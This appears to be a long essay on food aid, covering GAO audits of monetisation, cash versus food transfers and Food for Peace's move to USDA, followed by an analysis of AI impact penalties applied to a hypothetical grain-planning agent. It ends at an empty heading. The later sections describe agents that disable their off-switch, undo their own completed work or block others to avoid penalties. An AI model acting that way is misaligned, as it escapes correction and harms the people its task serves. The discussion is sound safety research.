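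### What the auditors found

GAO's 2011 audit is the most detailed test of whether the American checks worked. The auditors examined 87 cases between 2008 and 2010, each covering one food in one country and year, and compared the amount planned for sale with the country's commercial imports of that food. Planned sales exceeded Fintrac's suggested limit of 10 per cent of commercial imports in about half the cases, and exceeded 25 per cent in 24 cases. In 10 cases they were larger than all commercial imports of the food, with a maximum of 1,190 per cent.

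These figures show a risk to trade more directly than a risk to farmers. About 77 per cent of the food planned for sale was wheat, and a country that grows hardly any wheat has few wheat farmers to hurt. The ratio can also be high because earlier aid has driven out commercial imports. The ten highest cases are still worrying for farmers, because the planned sales exceeded all the commercial imports they could have replaced.

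USDA set its own sales limits with a spreadsheet, which it also called a usual marketing requirement. The formula was

maximum aid = consumption + exports + stocks − (production + imports).

GAO found errors in 8 of the 12 spreadsheets it reviewed, including totals smaller than the numbers that went into them. The department corrected these, but the method remains sensitive to small errors in its inputs, because the limit on aid is a small difference between large numbers. If a country consumes 500,000 tonnes, grows 300,000 and imports 180,000, with no exports or stocks, the limit is 20,000 tonnes. If an official overestimates consumption by 10 per cent, the limit rises to 70,000. In one spreadsheet, the consumption figure was more than double what the standard calculation gave.

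A country's consumption is normally calculated as production plus imports minus exports, adjusted for changes in stocks. Using that figure in the formula would leave almost no room for aid apart from the stocks. Most of the allowance therefore has to rest on a judgement that people need more food than they are getting. They may well need it, but a hungry family without money raises the estimate of need without buying anything at the market.

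GAO also found that both agencies had sometimes planned to sell more than their own assessments recommended. The agencies did not evaluate markets after sales, so they could not tell whether their checks had prevented harm or missed it. GAO recommended that they start, and both generally agreed.

Six years later, GAO's *International Food Assistance* (2017) found many of the same problems. The agencies were supposed to document their Bellmon determinations before signing agreements, but did not do so consistently. They also still had not required anyone to monitor or evaluate local markets, even though price data showed potential harm to them. Both agencies again agreed with the recommendations.

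USDA now has an internal review, the Market Analysis for Monetization, which considers how a planned sale would affect local production, substitute foods and American trade. USDA describes it as a key part of the Bellmon determination. The review moves the analysis from the charity that wants the money to the government. But the department isn't disinterested either, because it buys the food from American producers. The rules may change again, since Russell (2026) reports in *U.S. Food Aid (Part 10)* that the department recently asked for outside advice on monetisation.

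### Evidence that better analysis changed shipments

Defenders of monetisation can point to Mozambique. *The Evaluation of the Impacts of Title II Monetization Programs*, which covers 1997 to 2007, reports that earlier, badly coordinated deliveries had depressed the prices of local staples. In response, managers put one organisation with professional trading experience in charge of all sales and sold the food by auction. They also chose wheat and unprocessed cooking oil, because Mozambique grew almost no wheat and only a small part of the oilseeds it needed.

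These changes address known causes of harm. A single seller can avoid flooding the market with several charities' food at once, and an auction makes it harder to sell far below the market price. Choosing wheat avoids most direct competition with local crops, although some people will eat bread instead of maize.

*Monetization of Food Aid* makes a similar case for the charities more generally, noting that by the early 1990s they had good guidelines for analysing markets before a sale. But CARE, which had led the campaign for monetisation in the 1980s, turned against it from 2006 because it was inefficient. GAO's figures support that complaint, showing that over three years the government spent $722 million on buying and shipping food for sale, and the sales raised $503 million for projects. A market check that covers only how to sell food safely would leave out the option of sending the money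 instead.

The Mozambican example shows that past harm can lead to changes in later shipments, but it is harder to tell how often an analysis prevented harm. If a charity dropped a risky plan because it expected a negative determination, there may be no record of it, and the audits would then understate what the checks achieved. But an approval with no reported harm proves little if nobody recorded prices afterwards.

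The designers of an AI planner could avoid some of these problems. If the planner's reward depends on its plan going ahead, it should not write the only assessment of that plan, for the same reason a charity should not. An independent assessor would also need to compare its forecasts with later prices, including for plans it approved without concern, because its errors could otherwise go unnoticed for decades.

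## Cash, vouchers and local purchase instead of shipped food

A market check can lead an agency to reduce or cancel a harmful shipment, but the people it was meant for still need help. Donors have therefore looked for forms of aid that damage local markets less than grain from overseas. Any of these can still affect prices. Cash tends to raise food prices where the recipients live, while local and regional purchase, which means buying food aid in or near the country that needs it, tends to raise them where the agency buys.

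### How each form of aid moves prices

In the closed district that eats 1,000 tonnes of grain, a shipment of 100 tonnes lowered the price by 7.5 per cent because recipients ate only 40 tonnes more than usual. Suppose the agency instead gives them enough money to buy 100 tonnes, and they again want 40 tonnes extra. No grain has arrived, so the district is 40 tonnes short and, with the same elasticities, the price rises by 0.04 / 0.8, or 5 per cent.

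The result is the same if the agency buys 100 tonnes of the district's own grain and gives it out there. Recipients then buy 60 tonnes less, so total demand rises by 40 tonnes. If the agency instead buys the grain in a neighbouring district where people eat 5,000 tonnes, the price there rises by 2.5 per cent. The price where people receive the food still falls by 7.5 per cent, as it would if the grain had come from Kansas.

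| Form of aid | Price where recipients live | Price where the agency buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Grain from overseas** | Falls 7.5% | Hardly changes |
| **Grain from a neighbouring district** | Falls 7.5% | Rises 2.5% |
| **Grain from the same district** | Rises 5% | Same market |
| **Cash** | Rises 5% | No purchase |

Local purchase therefore helps the farmers who live near the agency's suppliers. It protects farmers near the recipients only if they are the suppliers.

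Cash also changes who loses. Farmers in the district now earn about 6.6 per cent more, since they sell slightly more grain at a higher price. At that price, a family that buys 60 kilograms a month and gets no cash loses the value of 3 kilograms. Such families are often poor, so wrongly leaving one off the list of recipients does more harm in a cash programme, which raises the price of grain, than in a food programme, which lowers it.

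As with shipped food, these effects shrink when traders can move grain, which may be why cash had no detectable effect on prices in the Mexican villages.

Vouchers, which recipients spend at chosen shops, come in two main kinds. A value voucher is worth a fixed sum, so a family that would have spent that much on food anyway can treat it like cash. A commodity voucher is good for a fixed quantity of food, so if the price rises, the agency pays the extra cost, not the family. If only a few shops are chosen, either kind can give them some power over prices.

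### The evidence on local purchase

Lentz, Passarelli and Barrett (2013), in *The Timeliness and Cost-Effectiveness of the Local and Regional Procurement of Food Aid*, compared American-funded local purchases, cash and vouchers in nine countries with food shipped from the United States to the same countries over the same period. The alternatives cut delivery time by nearly 14 weeks, or 62 per cent, which implies that a typical shipment took about five months. Buying grain locally cost less than half as much as shipping it, on average, but processed foods were not always cheaper to buy locally.

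GAO had found smaller savings in 2009. American food cost 34 per cent more than local food in sub-Saharan Africa and 29 per cent more in Asia, so buying locally would have saved about a quarter of the money. In Latin America, American food was 2 per cent cheaper, perhaps because the voyage is short. The difference in speed was about the same as in the later study. In ten African countries, food from overseas donors took 147 days to arrive, compared with 35 days for food bought in the country and 41 for food bought in the region.

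Faster delivery also reduces the risk of food arriving at harvest, because an agency that can get grain in five weeks can wait to see how bad the lean season is before ordering.

Local purchase could shift the harm to poor families in the places where agencies buy. Garg, Barrett and colleagues (2013) looked for this in seven countries in *Market Prices and Food Aid Local and Regional Procurement and Distribution*. In most cases, neither buying nor distributing the food had a statistically significant relationship with local prices or how much they fluctuated. There were a few exceptions, which they take as a reason to keep monitoring markets.

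This is reassuring about the purchases agencies actually made, but less so about much bigger ones. Sensible agencies buy where grain is plentiful and cheap, so a simple comparison could miss a price rise caused by their purchases, just as early studies mistook the effects of drought for those of aid.

*Tradeoffs or Synergies?* (Harou, Upton and colleagues, 2013) compared local purchase with shipping in Burkina Faso and Guatemala on more criteria, including food quality, recipients' preferences and benefits to small farmers. Local purchase often did at least as well as shipping, but neither method was better on every criterion in either country. The three 2013 studies are not fully independent, because Barrett worked on all of them, but government auditors had already reached a similar conclusion about cost in Africa and Asia, and about speed.

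### Food against cash in Niger

*The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (Hoddinott, Sandström and Upton, 2014) reports on a 2011 World Food Programme experiment that compared food with cash in Zinder, a region of eastern Niger. The researchers randomly assigned 27 worksites to cash and 25 to food. From April to June, villagers worked on public projects for 1,000 CFA francs a day (about $2) or for a day's food for a family of seven (3.5 kilograms of grain with some beans, oil and salt). From July to September, half the households kept receiving the same aid without having to work, so that they could tend their own fields.

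Families who received food ate better than those who received cash. The researchers scored diets by how often each family had eaten various kinds of food in the past week, giving more weight to the more nutritious ones. The share of families with an acceptable score was 11.8 percentage points higher with food than with cash in July, and 9.4 points higher in October. Most of the difference came from the beans and oil in the ration. Families with cash bought mainly cheap grain. By July, 36 per cent of them had bought more grain at once than they usually did, compared with 7 per cent of families who received food.

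The diet score does not measure quantity, so a sack of millet in the storeroom adds nothing to it. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because in July 6.2 per cent of the cash families said they had gone whole days without eating, compared with 1.7 per cent of the food families.

The cash also turned out to be worth less than the food, at only 85 to 98 per cent of its value during the programme. The planners had based the payment on prices from earlier years, but in April 2011 grain already cost at least as much as it usually does at the worst point of the lean season. The price rise also helps to explain the bulk buying, since families that expected grain to get more expensive had good reason to stock up.

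Cash did better in other ways. Families who received it spent more on seeds, hired labour and animal care, though the trial ended too soon to show whether their harvests improved. Cash was also cheaper to deliver. Each monthly transfer was worth about $55, and handing it over cost $12.91 for food and $4.00 for cash, so food cost 15 per cent more in total. With cash alone, the same budget could have reached another 741 households. (These figures leave out some set-up costs, such as a $6 smart card for each cash recipient.)

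The trial did not measure the effect on local prices, but the spending figures hint at it. Between April and June, families given cash spent an average of about 3,400 francs a month on bulk grain, while families given food spent about 640. Grain sellers therefore sold roughly 2,800 francs more bulk grain a month per family given cash, a ninth of the full monthly payment. Families given food sold or exchanged less than 5 per cent of it, but local sellers could still lose customers who no longer needed to buy.

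The trial covered only places where cash could work, since the organisers left out 13 villages whose access to markets was so poor that people with cash might have struggled to find enough food. The results also may not apply to richer places. Hoddinott and colleagues cite an experiment in Ecuadorian towns in which food increased calorie intake the most, while vouchers increased the variety of people's diets the most.

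### What the World Food Programme gives now

The World Food Programme still spends more on food than on cash and vouchers. In 2025 it spent $3.02 billion on food, or 45 per cent of its transfer costs, and $2.36 billion on cash and vouchers, or 35 per cent, according to its *Annual performance report for 2025* (2026). Most of the rest went on training and on services such as transport for other agencies. Food made up a larger share of daily rations than of spending, at 9.9 billion out of 15.8 billion rations.

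Cash has become a larger share of food assistance mainly because food deliveries have fallen faster. Between 2022 and 2025, the World Food Programme cut its food deliveries from 4.8 million tonnes to 2.3 million, while cash and vouchers fell from $3.3 billion to $2.2 billion. The programme bought 59 per cent of its food in developing countries in 2025, down from 71 per cent in 2023. The 2025 figure probably overstates local and regional purchase, since some of the food may have been shipped long distances between developing countries.

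The agency chooses between food and cash according to whether markets are working and whether local firms can handle the payments. It can also switch from one to the other during a response. After Hurricane Melissa struck Haiti in 2025, it gave food rations to 225,000 people, then moved to cash as markets reopened.

Diets in Niger improved because the ration contained beans and oil, but rations are not always that nutritious. Only 13 per cent of the food rations that the agency planned in 2025 met its own nutrition standard, largely because it was short of money and fortified food. A ration of plain grain would lack much of the advantage that food had in Zinder.

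### Why food can be better than cash

A sum of money buys less food when prices rise, but ten kilograms of rice is still ten kilograms. Gadenne and co-authors build on this in *In Kind Transfers as Insurance*, which treats a ration as protection against expensive food. Let p be the price of rice, q the size of the ration, and λ the value to the family of one more rupee. For a small ration, the average benefit is q × E[λp], where E means the average over good and bad months. A fixed cash payment worth the same on average gives q × E[λ] × E[p]. The ration is better by

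q × Cov(λ, p).

The covariance is positive if families need money most when rice is expensive. Suppose rice costs 20 rupees a kilogram in half the months and 40 in the rest, and an extra rupee is worth 1 to the family in cheap months and 1.5 in expensive ones. The average benefit of a 10-kilogram ration is (200 × 1 + 400 × 1.5) / 2, or 400. The average benefit of a steady 300 rupees in cash is (300 × 1 + 300 × 1.5) / 2, or 375.

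Nobody can observe λ directly, so Gadenne and co-authors used a shortage of calories as a sign that a family needed money badly, in surveys of more than 500,000 Indian households. When the market price of rice was 10 per cent higher, the share of households with enough calories was 1.3 percentage points lower, equivalent to about 16 million people. The entire effect came from the poorer half of households, so the covariance is positive for them.

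They then tested whether India's Public Distribution System protected people in practice. Between 2003 and 2012, Indian states changed who could use its ration shops and what the shops charged. An increase of 100 rupees in the value of the ration, about what the average user received, made calorie intake 68 per cent less sensitive to market prices, and at 147 rupees calorie intake no longer varied with those prices.

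The argument doesn't apply to farmers with grain to sell, who are better off when prices are high and would prefer help in the months when they are low. Cash that rose and fell with the local price would insure buyers just as well as food does, and in the model, payments that vary with the price are the better choice. But while the value of a food ration changes with the price automatically, a government adjusting cash payments would need frequent, reliable prices from every local market, which many poor countries don't collect.

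This insurance is probably worth most in cut-off districts, where prices swing widely, but shipped food also lowers prices most there. In a drought, aid that brings down unusually high prices hurts the few farmers who still have grain to sell and helps everyone who must buy. After a good harvest, buyers need little protection, and the same delivery mostly harms farmers.

Shipped food has another advantage over cash when the local market cannot supply more. If farmers in the closed district cannot grow more before the next harvest, the cash in the earlier example raises the price by 8 per cent instead of 5 and adds no food. Recipients eat more only because the higher price makes other people eat less, and only food from outside can increase the total.

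Parts of Haiti may be close to this. Action Against Hunger, a charity that works there, describes gangs cutting off transport between farms and markets. Haiti imports most of its food, and blocked roads into Port-au-Prince cause shortages and push up prices across the country. An aid convoy may be blocked too, but one that gets through brings food that cash could not have bought.

### Food for Peace after USAID

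By 2025, US government auditors had found that shipped food arrived more slowly than food bought nearby, and that it cost more in Africa and Asia. Food for Peace could spend some of its money on local food and cash aid. In February 2025, President Trump and Elon Musk announced the closure of USAID, which ran the programme. Eight days later, Tracey Mann, a congressman from Kansas, and half a dozen other lawmakers from farming states announced a bill to move Food for Peace to the Department of Agriculture. Most of USAID's other humanitarian work went to the State Department, but Food for Peace moved to the Department of Agriculture in December 2025 under an agreement between agencies.

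USDA released its first $452 million under the new arrangement in February 2026 and required that all the food come from the United States. The money was for seven countries: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, El Salvador, Ethiopia, Guatemala, Haiti, Kenya and Rwanda. Sam Vigersky, a former American humanitarian adviser, recounts this history in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's Revamped Food for Peace Bypasses the Countries Closest to Famine*. He argues that El Salvador and Rwanda had no emergencies, while Sudan, which had a famine, got nothing. USDA has not publicly explained its choice of countries.

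Food for Peace still buys American food. On 1 December 2026 Action Against Hunger announced $20 million from Food for Peace for a two-year project in Haiti, which includes 4,240 tonnes of fortified American food for malnourished women and children. This is one of the easier uses of shipped food to defend, because special nutrition products take few customers from people who sell ordinary grain, and buying processed food locally does not reliably save money.

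Congress has not yet made the move permanent. John Boozman, who chairs the Senate Agriculture Committee, wanted to include it in the next farm bill (Hoffmann, 2026, *USDA could regain food aid programs*). The bill failed to win a majority in his committee in August, when senators disagreed about nutrition programmes (Heller, 2026, *Senate farm bill stumbles in committee*). In November, Boozman was still urging Congress to pass the bill (Bergmeier, 2026, *Boozman presses ahead for farm bill*). Time is short, because a new Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses takes over in January 2027.

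### The case for USDA and the case against

Supporters point out that Food for Peace began at USDA in 1954 and that USDA already runs two other programmes that send American crops abroad. Boozman says USDA is better equipped than the State Department to manage aid built around American agriculture. Mann presented his bill as part of a drive against wasteful spending.

A more practical argument for farm-state control is that the programme might not exist without it. Morris (2026) reports in *Trump targeted an international food aid program* that Trump had tried to end Food for Peace and that farm-state legislators got it going again. If the real alternative to American wheat is no aid, even slow and expensive food is worth having, whether or not cash would work better. The argument is weaker if the same government will also give money. In June 2026 the State Department promised the World Food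 Programme $800 million for work in at least 37 countries (World Food Programme, *WFP welcomes announcement of major U.S. contribution*). Because of that contribution, a country missing from USDA's list may still get American help.

Critics object that USDA has no humanitarian mandate and little experience with emergencies. Vigersky notes that the department advertised for a contractor to write a manual for running the programme, while dozens of former Food for Peace staff worked at the State Department. He also reports a charge of rent-seeking, the use of political influence to obtain public money. On this view, the rule that all food must be American steers aid money to farmers, agricultural lobbyists and shipping companies.

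How much money is wasted by shipping food depends on where it goes. If GAO's old figures still hold, grain that costs $100 million to send to Africa would cost about $75 million to buy there, and the savings could feed a third more people. But three of the seven countries on USDA's list are in Latin America and the Caribbean, where GAO found that shipping was slightly cheaper on average.

American farmers gain little from this. The first purchase was about 211,000 tonnes, well under one per cent of a normal American wheat harvest and too little to affect the price most of them get. The firms that win the contracts gain much more and have good reason to lobby for the programme, while a maize grower in eastern Congo who loses customers can't vote in American elections.

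### When the sponsor gains from the side effect

It is too early to say whether the 2026 shipments have lowered prices near where they were delivered. The 211,000 tonnes are spread over seven countries, so any harm is likely to be local. But the rule on American food removed the two alternatives that could have kept prices from falling where a fall was likely.

By 2025 the government knew far more about the side effects of shipped food than it had in 1954, but the people with the most influence over the programme had other aims, and some of their constituents benefited from the older design.

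An AI planner would have the same weakness if its sponsor did. A good planner told to feed as many people as possible on a fixed budget would probably choose cash or nearby grain for much of Africa. If the sponsor also requires all the food to be American, the planner will ship it from the United States, correctly, given its instructions. An auditor who examined only the planner would find nothing wrong. To find the problem, the auditor would have to ask who added the requirement and what they stood to gain.

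Even safeguards that work can be removed. USAID's freedom to buy food locally lasted only as long as the government wanted it to, and an AI developer could likewise remove a limit on its planner once the limit became expensive. A safeguard is more likely to last if removing it requires the consent of someone who doesn't profit from the harm, or better still, someone who would suffer from it.

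## Penalising an AI planner for its impact

A sponsor who profits from a side effect has little reason to prevent it. Many AI developers do want to prevent side effects, but they can't list them all in advance. One proposal is an impact penalty, which penalises the system for any large change it causes in the world. Food markets are a hard test for this proposal, because a delivery that lowers the price can relieve a famine or leave farmers unable to sell their harvest at a profit.

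Lindner and colleagues write most versions of the idea as one formula:

total reward = R − λ × d(s, b)

R is the reward for the task, such as a point for each tonne delivered. The system's actions leave the world in state s, and b is the baseline, a reference state such as the world as it would have been if the system had done nothing. The deviation, d, measures how far s is from b, and λ is the penalty for each unit of deviation. The system ignores its impact when λ is zero and does as little as possible when λ is very high.

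With an impact penalty, the designer doesn't need to think of every side effect. A robot told to carry a box across a room would walk around a vase that nobody had mentioned, because breaking it would change the room. The penalty is also more flexible than a ban. A robot told to make an omelette can still break eggs if the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking them.

### Three ways to measure change

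Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by the options that an action closes off. They score how easily the agent can get from state x to state y as γ^N, where N is the number of steps it needs and γ is at most 1. A state it can never reach scores zero. The penalty, relative reachability, is the average loss across all states:

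d = (1/n) Σ max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

where n is the number of states and the sum runs over every state y. Suppose a room has ten possible states, all within reach if the agent does nothing, and γ is 1. Pushing a box into a corner might cut off six of them, for a penalty of 0.6, while pushing it sideways might cut off one, for 0.1. Some older penalties depended only on whether the agent could return to its starting state, so they came out the same for breaking one vase or a hundred.

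Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies some extra goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

Q_i is the most reward the agent could still earn on goal i after that action. Turner and colleagues divide the sum by what the agent could earn on all these goals if it did nothing, so that the units don't matter. The extra goals can be random, because an action that wrecks a room gets in the way of almost any goal. In the team's small simulated worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to make an agent cautious.

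Relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that expects people to switch it off could improve its prospects on every goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) proposes rewarding an agent for keeping later tasks possible. On its own, this reward could lead the agent to take away a person's meal so that it could still do tasks involving the food. The method therefore caps the reward for each later task at what the agent would have received under the baseline, where the person eats the meal.

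*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) criticises attainable utility preservation and the future-tasks method for measuring what the agent itself can still do. A grain planner that had put farmers out of business might still have the same money, lorries and suppliers as before. The farmers' losses would affect the penalty only if the designer had included goals that depend on those farmers.

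### From toy grids to language models

Researchers first tested all three methods in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of a few squares. Later work applied attainable utility preservation to more complex simulations, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), connected it to the problem of AI systems that seek power. But Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that impact measures still work only in fairly simple settings, because the system has to observe the state of the world. He would instead limit how many actions an agent can take on its own.

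Developers of agents built on language models mostly use narrower safeguards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes labels that mark a software tool as destructive or read-only, and a system called POLAR that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. These safeguards work better for deleting files than for ordering grain, because an order for 1,000 tonnes of maize destroys nothing and may be easy to cancel on the day the agent places it.

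In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied the penalty to language-model agents. Several smaller models score each action the main agent considers. The penalty adds up how far each score is from the score for a designated safe action. It counts differences in both directions, so a small model that rates an action much higher than the safe one adds to the penalty, as does one that rates it much lower.

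### Two shipments of grain

None of these methods uses prices, but measuring impact as a difference in price is a simple way to show what an impact penalty might do in a food market. In an imaginary district, maize normally costs 100. After a crop failure the price would reach 150 without aid, and aid that comes in time brings it down to 110. At the next harvest the price would be 100 without aid, but a late shipment cuts it to 85.

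| | Price without aid | Price with aid | Distance from price without aid | Distance from normal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Timely aid after a crop failure** | 150 | 110 | 40 | 10 |
| **Late aid at harvest** | 100 | 85 | 15 | 15 |

When the baseline is doing nothing and λ is 1, the planner receives a penalty of 40 for the shipment that relieved a shortage and 15 for the one that hurt farmers. The penalty is based only on how much each shipment lowered the price, and the helpful shipment lowered it more because the price started higher.

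Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant. If the penalty depends on the weight of waste released, the system will choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. Changing λ doesn't help, because it raises or lowers the penalty for all waste together.

Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, tested a similar case in a gridworld based on a Chinese story about a boy who smashes a water vat to save a child inside. In one version, the vat stood on the agent's shortest path to its goal. Without a penalty for side effects, the agent smashed the vat to get past and accidentally freed the trapped person in 98.7 per cent of episodes. With the penalty, it went around the vat, so it rescued the person in only 0.3 per cent of episodes. The rescue rate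 rose to 99.8 per cent when the researchers added a reward based on how the agent itself would fare in the trapped person's place.

### The normal price as a baseline

Measuring impact from the normal price of 100 seems to fix the grain example. The penalty is now 10 for the timely shipment and 15 for the late one. Doing nothing carries a penalty of 50 during the shortage, when the price would stay at 150, and none at harvest. Sending the timely shipment therefore lowers the planner's penalty by 40, while sending the late one raises it by 15, as a sensible agency would want.

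But the planner is now penalised for any departure from 100, whoever caused it. Suppose the government builds a road, and traders start bringing in maize at 80. Poor families eat better, but the planner incurs a penalty of 20 until the price goes back up. It could avoid the penalty by buying maize and locking it in a warehouse. Or suppose the government guarantees farmers 120 to encourage planting. A planner with full warehouses could avoid the penalty by selling enough maize to bring the price back down, which would undo the policy.

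Krakovna and colleagues found this behaviour in a simulated sushi restaurant, where dishes pass customers on a conveyor belt. The agent only had to walk to a certain square. When the baseline was the restaurant's starting state, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation both led the agent to take a dish off the belt before a hungry customer could eat it, because eating the sushi would have changed the restaurant permanently.

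The baseline could define "normal" more carefully, by allowing for the rise in maize prices before every harvest and with general inflation. But somebody would still have to decide whether 80 is the new normal after the road opens, and farmers and shoppers would probably disagree.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Krakovna and colleagues reasonably defend measuring impact from inaction. They accept that doing nothing can end badly, but they argue that the agent did not cause the bad outcome, so it is not a side effect. On this view, the task reward should give the planner its reason to relieve hunger, and the penalty should only discourage collateral damage. This division is difficult in the grain example because the penalty grows as aid lowers a famine price. The reward therefore has to outweigh a penalty that is highest when people most need help.

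Inaction can also do harm directly once a planner is in charge of something. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a highway, where doing nothing will probably cause a crash. A planner that has supplied a district for years is in a similar position, because farmers there have planted less in expectation of the aid, and a missed delivery would leave the district short of grain.

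When the baseline is a disaster, an agent can also avoid a penalty for causing lesser harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would lead to a crash that also spilled the coffee. Similarly, a planner managing a grain store might get no penalty for letting half the grain rot, since all of it would rot if nobody looked after it.

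### Late effects and undone work

Farmers may respond to a low price months later by planting less, and the smaller harvest comes months after that. A penalty therefore has to cover effects that nobody can see when the planner acts.

Turner and colleagues used a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. To detect delayed harm, their planning agents simulated both choices up to nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of the gridworld. A grain planner that simulated six months might detect the fall in price but miss the smaller harvest that followed. The simulations also assumed that the agent would do nothing after its first action, so a planner that planned to store half a shipment until prices rose would be penalised as if it had no such plan.

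Looking further ahead would still leave some problems unsolved. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. Unless it closes the door, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so it gets no further penalty for leaving the door open.

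Late food aid could produce an even worse incentive. When the planner orders the grain, its simulation shows the price falling from 100 to 85 at harvest, and it receives a penalty of 15. A week later, the price will still fall to 85 if the planner does nothing. If it then sends the ship's cargo to a warehouse, the price stays at 100, which is 15 higher than if it had done nothing. A penalty that counts changes in both directions would add another 15 for preventing the harm.

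Comparing the outcome with a world in which the planner never acted would remove that penalty, but it could lead the planner to undo its own work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated worlds, an agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. With this baseline, the agent collected its reward and then, under several versions of the penalty, put the vase back on the belt. A planner rewarded for tonnes delivered might bring maize to a hungry district, collect its reward, and then buy the maize back until the price returned to 150.

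Lindner and colleagues point out that undoing one's work is sometimes right. The shopper should close the door, but the agent should not put the vase back. They suggest distinguishing between changes the agent made only as a means to its goal and changes that follow from achieving it. A planner could then release the lorries it had hired but would have to leave the food where it was. This distinction is harder to apply to the price of maize, because the low price that helps hungry families who are not on the list also hurts farmers.

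### How large to make the penalty

Suppose the planner earns 30 points for either grain shipment because its reward counts only tonnes. With doing nothing as the baseline, the timely shipment scores 30 − 40λ and the late one scores 30 − 15λ. The planner sends any shipment that scores above zero, so it sends both if λ is below 0.75, only the late one if λ is between 0.75 and 2, and neither if λ is above 2. No value of λ makes it send only the timely shipment, which is the helpful one.

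Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does its job, which should reduce the risk of releasing an agent that isn't cautious enough. In this market, the first shipment the agent makes as λ falls would hurt farmers. Lindner and colleagues warn of a related danger, that a small decrease in λ can take an agent straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

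A defender of the penalty could fairly blame the reward. If the timely shipment earned 100 points and the late one 20, any λ between about 1.33 and 2.5 would allow the first and block the second. But writing a reward that distinguishes a famine from a glut already solves much of the problem.

Overman and Bayati adjust λ while the system runs:

next λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ measures the harm from the last action on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. They tested this on games from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventures with moral choices. In one game, an agent with no penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 per cent and scored 54.0. With a target of 10 per cent, the rate fell to 10.9 per cent and the score to 49.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate was 12.7 per cent and the score 55.5, so the penalty did not measurably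 lower the score.

The same method would do badly in the grain market if sending nothing were the designated safe action, because the method assumes the safe action does no harm. Harm from a late shipment would raise λ, and harmless months would slowly lower it. λ would end up close to 2, where the planner occasionally sends the late shipment and never sends the timely one. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a safe action can be hard to specify, and that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

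Slow feedback is a further problem. Suppose a planner makes one decision a month and learns of any harm a year later. If λ starts at zero, the step size is 0.1 and the target is 10 per cent, Overman and Bayati's formula guarantees only that the average harm after five years is at most 65 per cent. This is a worst case. The agents in the games came much closer to their targets, but they had immediate feedback.

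In the games, the safe action was the one that broke the fewest moral rules. A grain planner could use a similar rule if it had a way to compare the harm of sending food with the harm of not sending it. During a shortage, its safe action might then be to send food.

### Whose loss counts

Impact is "in the eye of the beholder", as Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, puts it. A traffic jam matters a great deal to people who are late for work and hardly at all to anyone else. A designer could therefore add up people's losses instead of measuring the change in price:

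d = Σ w_h × max(loss_h, 0)

The loss to household h is how much worse off the household is than it would have been without the aid, and w_h is the weight given to that loss. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues suggested a similar weighting for states of an AI agent's environment, with weights based on human feedback.

Suppose farmers who get no aid have 100 tonnes to sell during the shortage and 600 tonnes at harvest. The timely shipment costs them 40 a tonne, or 4,000 in total, and the late one costs them 15 a tonne, or 9,000. With equal weights, the late, harmful shipment now has the higher penalty, and for some values of λ the planner would reject it but still send the timely one. If the farmers who still have maize after a crop failure are mostly richer, giving their losses a lower weight would widen the gap between the two penalties.

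But the designer had to know who sells maize, how much and when, and had to decide not to offset farmers' losses with buyers' gains. Offsetting them would turn the penalty into a general measure of welfare. The late shipment might then score well, since most of the poorest people buy more food than they sell.

In a 2019 online discussion, *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, one contributor suspected that a workable impact measure would need about as much human input as teaching the system human values directly, which would make the penalty unnecessary. The discussion also quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who thought it would be hard to design a measure that doesn't depend on human values, prevents every catastrophe and still leaves the system useful.

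An impact measure that counted every change would be useless, because it would rate no action as low-impact. Any action moves air molecules, alters later weather and eventually affects which people are born, so somebody has to choose which changes matter. Another contributor replied that a penalty can depend on human values, as long as it is easier to specify than everything people care about.

Food aid gives this reply some support. Economists who disagree about how much farmers lose still tend to look at the same few things, such as grain prices, harvests and whether poor households buy or sell food. That list is much shorter than a list of everything people value. However, how much a farmer's loss should count against a buyer's gain is a political question that better data won't settle.

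Some researchers rank an agent's aims instead of penalising harm. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* requires an agent first to keep harm to the people it affects within acceptable limits, and only then to pursue its own objective. It contrasts this with earlier work by Saisubramanian and others, in which the agent puts its assigned task first and reduces side effects as far as it can within a fixed limit on lost performance. A strict limit on harm would stop most food aid, because some farmer nearly always loses. Under the task-first rule, an agency might give up 5 per cent of its deliveries to protect farmers, which a donor seems more likely to accept.

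Lindner and colleagues suggest that the system ask a person when the penalty is high. This looks like the best use of a crude measure. If the predicted price change were 40, the system would send the plan to an official, who would see that the crop had failed and approve the shipment. The late shipment has a change of only 15, so the threshold would have to be lower than that for anyone to catch it.

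### A penalty for harming absent teams

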